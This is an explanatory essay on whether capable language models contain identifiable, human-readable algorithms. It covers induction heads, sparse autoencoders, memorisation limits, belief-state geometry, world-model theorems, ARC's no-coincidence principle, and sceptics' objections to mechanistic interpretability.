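# Identifiable algorithms in language models: the claim and its importance for AI safety

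## What the claim says

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does by examining its internal computation as well as its inputs and outputs. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defines the field in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* as reverse engineering a network's learned weights into "human-interpretable algorithms". This definition presupposes that the network contains algorithms. In its most general form, the assumption is that every sufficiently capable language model contains identifiable algorithms, meaning step-by-step procedures that are simpler than the network and whose steps correspond to what it computes internally. The assumption matters for AI safety because many researchers hope to check a model's honesty or aims by examining its computation, which they can do only if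 people can follow that computation.

### The network and its training

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It uses two kinds of numbers, called weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while the model runs; the largest models have billions or even trillions of them. The model computes new activations for each text.

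At every token position, a transformer keeps a long list of activations called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to it twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the list as h and the two additions as h′ = h + Attn(h) and h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). The Attn term comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at each position it can draw on, and the better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the list by a weight matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron and maps the result back with another matrix. Because layers only add to the residual stream,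 the final activations are a sum of contributions, and a researcher can examine what any one head or MLP contributed.

Training starts from random weights. For each token in a huge body of text, the training program computes a loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody specifies how the model should make its predictions, so it can learn a lookup table, a rule of grammar or a procedure for addition if that improves them. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, who started the research programme, contrasts this with ordinary software, which people write as source code and then compile. Training turns an objective directly into parameters, without "anything like source code in the middle".

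### The induction head

The induction head is the standard small example of an algorithm inside a language model. It finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it: [A][B] … [A] → [B]. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described it, in tiny transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs.

Two attention heads in different layers carry out the rule on a string such as "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where each word counts as one token.

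1. A head in the earlier layer copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The position of "sat" now carries the extra information "comes after *cat*".
2. The induction head, in the later layer, works at the end of the string, where the current token is "cat". Its query matches any position that carries "comes after *cat*", and "sat" is the only one.
3. The induction head copies "sat" from that position to the end of the string, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

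Once "sat" is added to the string, the same steps produce "on", and the model can repeat the whole phrase this way. A one-layer transformer has no induction heads because the later head depends on the earlier head's output.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, point out that this rule is an algorithm and not a memorised table of word sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of all the pairs [A][B] would need 2.5 billion entries. The rule covers every pair, including pairs that never occurred in training. They therefore test for induction heads on random tokens, where memory of the training text doesn't help. They feed the model a random sequence, repeat it, and check whether the head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's probability.

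They also tested how much the induction heads matter by switching off attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all, across 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models, in-context learning fell greatly when they removed the induction heads. For large models they had mostly correlations, mainly that the heads form at the same point in training as in-context learning jumps, and they call this case "preliminary and indirect".

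### Where the programme came from, and its vocabulary

Researchers looked for meaning inside neural networks long before transformers, and Barez and colleagues trace this work back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 research on how concepts are spread across many units. The current programme dates from March 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reported on thousands of hours spent studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They made three speculative claims, that networks consist of understandable features, that weights join these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They modelled these on Theodor Schwann's three claims of 1839 about living cells, and noted that his last claim was badly wrong. Olah and others then applied the approach to language models at the AI company Anthropic, where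 the work on induction heads followed in 2021 and 2022. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. Since then the field has divided between researchers who still want a complete account of a model's computation and those content with partial tools that serve a particular safety task.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, as a single neuron or as a direction in its activations (a weighted combination of neurons). For example, some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves at a particular angle. In the 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah says the term is "surprisingly hard" to define. If a feature has to be a property that people can articulate, the definition excludes features that people do not understand, and "networks consist of understandable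 features" becomes true by definition. If any function of the input counts, "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah prefers to describe features as the independent units that a representation decomposes into, which leaves open whether anyone can understand them.

A *circuit* is a part of the network's computation graph that produces a given behaviour. The two cooperating heads above are one.

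Single neurons are often hard to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. How far this holds in large language models is still disputed. Sharing also makes weights hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

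Researchers try to undo the sharing with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If h is the original list of activations, ĥ the reconstruction and z the list of feature strengths, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|. The first term penalises errors, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The formula does not reward features for being meaningful, but researchers hope that the features that give a sparse description will also make sense.

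In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require evidence from three tests before they will say that activations represent a property. A *probe*, which is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations, must find the property. Performance must drop when the researcher removes the activations that carry it (*ablation*). Replacing those activations with ones from another input (*patching*) must make the model err in a predictable way. In the cat example, a probe might read "comes after *cat*" at the position of "sat". If a researcher patches in "comes after *dog*" at that position and ends the string with "The dog", the model should now predict "sat". A probe alone would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

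### The claim in its holders' words

In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk at a workshop on AI safety, Nanda (2024) gives the field's "core hypothesis" as "models learn human-comprehensible algorithms". Models learn structure because it helps them predict the next token, but training doesn't reward them for making it legible, so people have to decipher it. He compares this to recovering at least some of the source code from a compiled program.

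Olah's note takes the same comparison much further. In it, the parameters are the compiled program, the architecture is the machine that runs it, the activations are its memory, and the features are its variables. Olah uses the analogy to explain how people could understand a language model even though it has too many possible inputs to go through. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 make about 10⁴⁷ different strings. Programmers understand software with equally vast input spaces because the code is a finite description whose length does not grow with the number of inputs, and because they can divide the program's memory into variables that make sense one at a time. Olah infers that understanding a language model depends on dividing its activations in the same way.

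He expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and he treats the full set of parameters as the description to understand. So he claims mainly that this description can be made readable, and says little about its length. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a more ambitious aim, which is a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

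Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to state what has to be true for any of this to succeed, and call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence. The weak form holds that they can understand most of its important behaviour. Both forms allow people as much time, good explanation and mechanical help as they need. Both apply only to an intelligence that has "implicit explanatory knowledge", meaning that it has learned structure that carries over to new cases. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise the principle as one about "generalising algorithms", and they acknowledge in a footnote that models sometimes memorise answers or fall back on "bags of faulty heuristics". The intelligence must also belong to a certain "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define.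 They say they offer no argument that the principle is true, but stating it is useful because it makes the assumption explicit. If even the weak form is false, they think interpretability researchers should reconsider what they are working on.

### Why the bare claim is trivial

Taken literally, the claim that a network contains an algorithm is true of any transformer, even one with random weights that has learned nothing. A transformer applies a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and a few other operations to a finite list of numbers. Writing down that sequence together with the weights gives a program that reproduces the model's every output.

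To explain what is missing, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level is what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level is the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the physical or numerical means of carrying out that procedure. Researchers know almost everything about a neural network's implementation but very little about its algorithm.

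To be substantial, the claim must also say that the algorithm is simpler than the network, that its steps match the network's own, and that a person can follow it. The steps matter because a pocket calculator and a schoolchild can both get 34 + 58 right by different methods, so a description of the child's method doesn't explain the calculator. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts also closely match the model's activations at each layer. Researchers have proposed different technical criteria for how close the match must be before a network "implements" an algorithm.

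### Four claims in one

With these additions the claim comes apart into four, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

- The existence claim: the network's behaviour on a task comes from an algorithm much shorter than the network or a table of its answers.
- The readability claim: people can understand that algorithm.
- The uniqueness claim: the evidence picks out one algorithm and rules out incompatible ones.
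- The scale claim: researchers can recover the algorithms in the largest models, and for most of what those models do.

A model may contain an algorithm that people can't understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. They worry in particular about "alien concepts", which a model relies on but nobody can translate into human terms. For example, a network might evaluate chess positions by adding up a dozen quantities. Each has a brief formula, the evaluation fails if any one is removed, and none corresponds to anything a player has noticed or could learn to notice. People could carry out this procedure with pencil and paper, but they couldn't say why it works. However, a concept that seems strange at first may still turn out to be understandable. Olah and colleagues were puzzled by a family of neurons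 in InceptionV1 that turned out to respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which is a sensible way to find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

A readable algorithm may not be the only one that fits the evidence. An induction head, for example, might copy what followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or what followed the first. The two rules agree on every string in which the token has occurred just once before, so a researcher who tests only such strings has two clear explanations that cannot both be right. The string "The cat sat. The cat slept. The cat" distinguishes them, because the first rule predicts "slept" and the second predicts "sat". Sometimes, though, two methods agree on every possible input. A person can add hours on a twelve-hour clock by ordinary addition, subtracting twelve where necessary, or by turning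 a dial. Only evidence from inside the system can then show which method is used, and even that evidence may fit more than one algorithm. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction in a model's activations that makes the model refuse requests or stop refusing them. Finding one does not show that it is the only representation of refusal in the model, or the whole of it.

Even if the evidence supports only one algorithm in a small model, the scale claim can still fail. Elhage and colleagues worked out from the weights how induction heads operate in two-layer transformers without MLPs. That analysis is much harder in large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. In a large model, the name therefore describes what a head does, and the two-step mechanism behind it is an inference. Understanding induction heads with certainty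 would also not explain most of what a large model does.

Some of the four claims can hold even if earlier ones fail. For example, an automated tool might produce a readable account of every part of a very large model, but produce a different account when run again. Something like the scale claim would then hold without the uniqueness claim.

### Two senses of "identifiable"

In ordinary speech, to identify something is to find and recognise it. An algorithm is identifiable in this sense if researchers can extract it from the weights and activations and understand it, which depends on readability and scale. Statisticians use the word more strictly, calling a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would be compatible with only one value of it. For example, if an instrument shows only the sum of two numbers, no amount of readings can identify the numbers themselves. An algorithm is identifiable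 in this stricter sense if it is the only one that fits the data, which is the uniqueness claim.

People easily confuse the two senses. A team that has found a circuit, checked it by ablation and described it in a paragraph has identified an algorithm in the everyday sense, but a reader may think the team has also ruled out the alternatives. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also intend the strict sense. They write of *the* explanation inside a model and say that it is unique, but the footnote that should point to their argument for uniqueness has a broken cross-reference in the published paper.

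### "Every" and "sufficiently capable"

The claim can be very weak or strong depending on what "every" means. If it means that every capable model contains at least one identifiable algorithm, a single induction head in each model would satisfy it, and little would follow for safety. If it means that every capability of every such model runs on an identifiable algorithm, one well-established exception would refute it. The strong form of Explanatory Optimism is close to this second reading. The weak form uses the word "most", so it allows exceptions, but nobody has yet said how to count behaviours to tell whether researchers have understood most of them.

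The claim applies only to "sufficiently capable" models, so it can't be refuted by networks that fail to generalise. Networks trained on randomly scrambled data, for example, can only memorise it, and nobody expects to find an algorithm in them. But if nobody fixes the threshold for "sufficiently capable" in advance, the claim becomes too easy to defend. If a strong model turned out to run on thousands of unrelated rules of thumb, a defender could reply that it had not really generalised, and could say the same of any other counterexample. To keep the claim testable, researchers have to measure a model's capability by its results on inputs unlike those in training before they look inside it.

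A counterexample would be a model that passes such a measure on some task by using many small, separate rules that have no shorter description. Nanda thinks models probably contain "an enormous stack of heuristics" alongside structure that people can reason about. He says a researcher who wants to explain 99.9% of a model's performance will probably have to deal with a long tail of these heuristics, but one who wants only the broad outline often will not. Whether a model counts against the claim could therefore depend on how precise the explanation has to be.

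Proving that a particular model is a counterexample is harder than describing one. When an audience member asked Nanda whether he had tried to falsify the hypothesis, he answered that it is "really hard to falsify", because a failure to understand a network may only show a lack of skill. He had given up on a project about how models recall facts because of superposition, and then saw sparse autoencoders offer a new way to approach the problem. A success, by contrast, can establish that a given algorithm is present in a given model. Critics can make the test fairer by specifying in advance the task, how accurate an explanation must be and how long it may be. Repeated failure under those conditions would still not prove that the model is a counterexample, but it would give defenders of the claim specific evidence to answer.

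## Why a capable model might have to contain algorithms

Failing to find an algorithm in a model proves little, so it would help to know from the model's capabilities, without examining its weights, whether it must contain one. Several arguments address this question, based on the limits of a model's storage, what good prediction requires, what pursuing goals requires, and a general view about mathematical coincidences. Each rules out some possibilities, but usually not enough to show that the model must contain an algorithm.

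### Limited storage

There are about 10²⁰ ways to choose two ten-digit numbers to add. Each sum takes about 34 bits to write down, so a complete table of answers would need about 3.4 × 10²¹ bits.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a transformer can store. The researchers trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (weights), on sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict better than chance only by remembering them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 704 bits of information. The researchers measured memorization as the number of bits that the trained model's predictions saved in encoding each sequence. As they enlarged the dataset, the total number of bits saved rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Training with 32-bit parameters instead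 of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters holds 3.6 × 10¹² bits, about a billionth of the table. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a lower figure of about 2 bits per parameter when training repeated each made-up fact 1,000 times, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random labels. The conclusion is the same whichever estimate is used, because a 16-bit parameter can't hold more than 16 bits, and even at that limit the model would be about 200 million times too small to store the table.

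The newest measurements don't show that a parameter can hold unlimited information, so they don't undermine this argument. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched much harder for good training settings and let each model see every fact up to 40,000 times. They found that the width a one-layer transformer needs to memorise N random facts grows only with the logarithm of N, over a range from 45 to 49,920 facts. If that trend continued, a modest transformer could memorise an enormous table. But their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and in their experiments the vocabulary grew with the number of facts. If it grows in proportion to N, the total number of parameters grows roughly as N log N, and so does the information in N random facts.

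Basareh and colleagues also cite a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorise N facts. Memorising 10²⁰ sums would then take only ten billion parameters, but the answers contain more than 10²¹ bits, so each parameter would need a precision of hundreds of billions of bits.

The training data could not have supplied the table either. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if every token were a complete worked sum, the data would cover only about one pair in seven million. If a tester tries a thousand random pairs and finds no mistakes, they can therefore be confident that the model is doing something other than recalling answers.

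Limited storage doesn't prove that the model uses a compact algorithm. A table of all sums of two *five-digit* numbers has 10¹⁰ entries of about 18 bits each, and would take up only 5% of the trillion-parameter model's storage. The model could split each ten-digit number in half, look up two sums and carry once. Or it could hold more than three billion separate thousand-bit rules, each covering some class of sums. The table of single-digit sums that a schoolchild learns fits into less than a thousand bits. Limited storage allows any method between the schoolchild's and the three billion rules, and only experiments on real models can show what they use.

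Some evidence suggests that limited capacity leads models to learn shared rules. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual samples until their capacity was full. With more data, this memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. The researchers suggest that this may be because a full model has to share information between samples. Basareh and colleagues found that transformers need less capacity to store facts with a regular structure, such as relations that hold in both directions, so training can exploit regularities. But as models grow, limited capacity matters less for any single task, and a trillion-parameter model has plenty of room for an inefficient method of addition. Arbitrary facts, such as the capitals of countries, also follow no rule that training could find, so a list is already their shortest description.

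### Optimal prediction

A different argument comes from computational mechanics, a theory of what a system must keep track of to predict a sequence as well as possible. Its standard examples are hidden Markov models, which are machines that produce tokens while moving between states that an observer can't see. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the theory with a machine that has three hidden states:

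- State A always produces 0 and moves to B.
- State B always produces 1 and moves to C.
- State C produces 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to A.

The output repeats the pattern 0, 1, random. An observer who knows the machine but not its current state starts by giving each of the three states a probability of ⅓, then revises these probabilities after every token. The three probabilities are the observer's *belief state*.

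| Tokens seen | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ |
| 10 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After "10" and after "01", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the strings become "100" and "010", after which the correct predictions are opposite. A predictor that had merged the two belief states could not determine which prediction was correct. An optimal predictor, though trained only to predict the next token, must therefore distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures, even when they give the same probabilities for the next token.

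The revision follows Bayes' rule. If η is the list of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a matrix whose entries give the probability of producing token x while moving from one state to another, the new list is η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**). The numerator combines each state's probability with the chances of producing x while moving from it to each next state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one.

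The requirement is strict for a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and passes on only a summary. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens at every position, so it's less obvious that it needs a summary. Shai and colleagues therefore tested the hypothesis that transformers represent belief states. They trained a small transformer on the output of a three-state machine called Mess3, whose possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers of the model's final residual stream to the correct belief state for each input. The map reproduced the fractal, including on held-out inputs. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal disappeared, so the fractal was not just an artifact of the fitting.

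In Mess3, the belief state and the next-token probabilities carry the same information, so this result alone can't show that the model tracks more than the next token. A second machine produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ, and many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's internal representations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). No single layer held the belief states, so Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all layers to find them.

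Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended this to six open language models not trained on such machines. They prompted each language model with 20,000 letters produced by a hidden Markov model, and did this for 40 different hidden Markov models, chosen partly because the language models could learn to predict them. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Balcells and colleagues then replaced the part of the activations that the probe had found. Predictions stayed about as good when the replacement matched the correct belief state, and became much worse when it matched an unrelated one, so the language models use this information to make predictions.

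Even so, the models did not predict as well as the belief states would allow. Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in the study, was typically as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that a rule of thumb about recent tokens could achieve this accuracy without any belief state. They found that the middle of the network often contained enough information for better predictions than the model made, which may explain the shortfall.

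Evidence from ordinary language is thinner. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar structures in a pretrained language model, where the hidden states might be things like the style of a passage or the grammatical role of a word. Only one candidate group of features passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

The theory establishes which distinctions a predictor must preserve, but we can infer little from it about the steps that produce them. Shai and colleagues state that they didn't test whether their transformers contain a circuit for Bayesian updating. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) develops the idea that a transformer's architecture limits the form such updating can take. The theory also doesn't require belief states to be represented linearly, since a hand-built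 transformer solves the second task perfectly without representing them that way.

The argument is also weaker for language than for small machines. The updating rule for Mess3 is very short, because it needs only three small matrices. But a hidden Markov model can describe any source of text if it is allowed infinitely many states, so the existence of belief states does not imply a short rule for updating them. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the belief state to have more dimensions than the residual stream. A language model would then have to keep a compressed version, and the theory of optimal prediction does not determine what it would keep.

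### Agents and world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. This model estimates, for every state and action, the probability that the action leads to each possible next state.

The proof requires several assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The probabilities never change, every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions. The agent has a *policy*, meaning a rule that determines its next action from its history and its goal. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and n is the goal's depth. On every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible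 chance. The policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof includes a procedure for extracting the estimate from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3, and a researcher wants to recover this number from a robot's behaviour.

1. The researcher offers the robot two alternative goals. It can press a red button and then push the door 50 times, closing it in between, so that it opens *at most* k times. Or it can press a green button and then do the same so that the door opens *more than* k times.
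2. The robot can press only one button first. A competent robot presses the one for the goal it is more likely to achieve.
3. The researcher repeats the offer with every k from 0 to 50. The robot presses green when k is small and switches to red at about k = 15. Since 15 is the median number of openings, the researcher estimates the probability as 15/50, or 0.3.

A goal of fifty pushes has depth 101. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, but the formula bounds the resulting error. With δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true value.

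The bound becomes tighter as the agent achieves longer goals, but it is loose for rare events. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the error could be as large as 0.005, which is five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the conditions and have almost no useful information about unlikely outcomes. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

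They tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents they trained failed completely on some goals, which violates the assumptions, but the average error still fell in proportion to 1/√n. The method seems to work even when agents are somewhat incompetent, at least in small environments.

The theorem identifies a world model but not the procedure that uses it, because the extraction relies only on the agent's behavior. A robot with a stored list of which button to press for each k would make the same choices as one that works out the odds, so the researcher would extract 0.3 from both. The storage argument might rule out such lists for an agent with a vast range of goals, but that agent could still use a patchwork of rules. The theorem also doesn't require a vast range, since its proof needs competence on only about n goals for each probability. Richens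 and colleagues accept that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it in planning.

The world model is called "identifiable" in the statistician's sense because the policy fixes the transition probabilities within the error bound. These probabilities describe the environment, not the network's internal steps. When two variables change together, the probabilities generally don't show which influenced the other. The model is also not guaranteed to be compact. A full list of transition probabilities for the small test environment has 2,000 entries, and the number grows with the square of the number of states.

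Other proofs relax the assumption that the agent can see everything, which matters because an assistant can't see most of the world it acts on. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only good average performance and allows random choices and hidden states. He proves that such an agent needs a memory that works like a belief state. The proof treats each prediction as a bet and shows that an agent that often bets wrongly must perform badly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the original theorem to agents that can't see everything. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that have to work out their task from experience. Since nobody can test such an agent by giving it different goals, any world model has to be in its memory.

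An agent with a narrow aim needs far less information about its environment than one with broad aims. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for maximising reward carries n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. The paper makes no claim about the form in which the agent holds this information.

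### The no-coincidence principle

The most general argument comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers' no-coincidence principle, which holds that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for any other result. If the digit 3 turned out to make up 11%, they would expect to find an explanation.

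The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about circuits. A reversible circuit is one in which every gate can run backwards. If such a circuit has 30 input bits and 30 output bits, about a million of its possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet in some circuits none does, for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

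ARC conjectures that there is always such a reason and that a computer can check it efficiently. Specifically, there should be a fast program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice about it. For every circuit with the surprising property, some advice of reasonable length must make the program accept, while for 99% of random circuits, no advice may do so. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would amount to the claim that NP = coNP, a famous open question in computer science, so ARC presents its version as a much weaker form of that claim.

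A trained language model also has a very surprising property, which is that its loss is far lower than that of a network with random weights. If all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation, then something about the structure of the weights explains this low loss. Unlike the argument from storage, this argument covers the whole network, including any patchwork of rules, because the patchwork would itself be the explanation.

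ARC does not expect people to understand these explanations, and doesn't think it safe to assume that people will understand the structures that matter for safety. It therefore wants to feed the explanations to programs that estimate how often a model will fail badly, or that detect when it produces a good answer for an unusual reason. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explains the advantage over ordinary testing. A behaviour with probability p may take about 1/p random tests to find, whereas a program that analyses the weights might estimate p without ever observing the behaviour. Its method would be *heuristic*, in that it would assume, for instance, that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) introduced this approach.

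Even if the principle is true, an explanation may be about as long as the circuit it explains, or longer, because the conjecture requires only that its length not grow too fast with the circuit's size. The principle therefore gives no reason to expect an algorithm much shorter than the network. ARC acknowledges that the advice that the checking program accepts might not describe structure in any natural way. The principle also does not cover every unlikely outcome. Jacob Hilton, who works on the project, points out that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1% chance, about ten will happen, and there need not be a reason behind each one.

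The conjecture remains unproved. ARC suspects that if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, but this is not evidence that it is true.

More concrete progress has come from a related idea, the *matching sampling principle*. It holds that for any network architecture with typical random weights, some method that works from the weights can estimate average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs, given the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that matches the accuracy of sampling with less computation, for networks made only of wide MLP layers. The method starts from statistics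 of the inputs, such as their means, variances and some higher-order quantities, and calculates how each layer changes them. The paper calls the wider conjecture bold, because it would imply that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

These networks had random weights and had learned nothing. A trained network will differ from what the method expects, so someone has to find the learned structure and supply it as advice. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher gives his own view of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) agenda. He admits that the team does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and says continued failure would be "a huge red flag". He also suggests that a network's weights could hide its algorithm. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient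 observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure form during training.

The same essay complicates the existence claim with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, without a training set. The rules of the games, the learning procedure and a random seed make up a very short program that reproduces its entire network. Yet someone who reads this short program learns nothing about how AlphaZero chooses a move. It isn't the kind of algorithm the existence claim is about, because its steps are not the ones the network carries out. Most language models have no comparably short program, because it would have to include the training text. In the case Morris and colleagues mention, the text takes up about 7 terabytes and the model only 32 gigabytes.

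### Which claims the arguments support

These arguments support the existence claim most strongly, but none of them proves it. A model has too little storage for a table of answers to every large addition, so one that adds large numbers correctly must use a far shorter description. The claim also requires that description to be much shorter than the network, which depends on whether training tends to produce a short method when there is room for a long one. The results on prediction and agency make it likely that capable models contain organised information about hidden states and the effects of actions. An algorithm needs such information to work on, so researchers have a reason to look for one and some idea of what its variables might be.

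None of them supports the readability claim. The researchers could read belief states in the experiments because they had designed the machines, and ARC assumes in its programme that readability may fail.

The support for the uniqueness claim is indirect. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequence of tokens, but Shai and colleagues note that what any optimal predictor must track has a standard minimal description. The theorem on agents similarly narrows down the environment's transition probabilities. In both cases the information a system needs is unique, but many procedures could compute or use it. Experiments are needed to show whether separately trained networks nonetheless learn the same procedure.

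This work adds little support to the claim about scale. Balcells and colleagues found belief states in models with up to nine billion parameters, but the hidden processes were tiny and the researchers knew in advance what to look for. ARC's method would in principle apply to an entire large model, but so far it works only on untrained networks.

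## Why there may be no readable algorithm to find

A model too small to store a table of answers must produce them some other way, but it could do so by applying millions of special rules or by following a procedure that no person can understand. Several sceptics think capable models work in one of these ways. Others accept that a readable algorithm may exist but doubt that anyone can reliably extract it. These arguments apply to different parts of the claim, so a good reply to one may not answer another.

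### The length of a faithful account

An account that predicts a model's answers about arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of minor composers, has to list those answers. Compressing the list rarely makes it much shorter, because any compression method shortens fewer than one in 500 of the possible strings of a given length by ten bits or more.

Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so a book of 100,000 words contains about 600,000 bits. At Morris and colleagues' 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model can hold as much information as six million books. A person who read one a day would need more than 16,000 years. Even if every character carried eight bits, the model could hold as much as 750,000 books.

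In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think it unlikely that anyone could distil the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model could probably be far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. They add that a short summary leaves out rare cases, where the risks often are.

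The best reply is to separate stored facts from the procedure that uses them. A directory program may hold a hundred million telephone numbers, but the code that finds one is a few lines long, and anyone who has read those lines knows how the program answers every query. Researchers could likewise understand how a model retrieves and combines facts without reading them all. The existence claim also concerns one task at a time. If the six million books were divided equally among a million tasks, each task would take up six. That is much longer than a paragraph, but engineers already maintain programs of that length by reading the parts they need.

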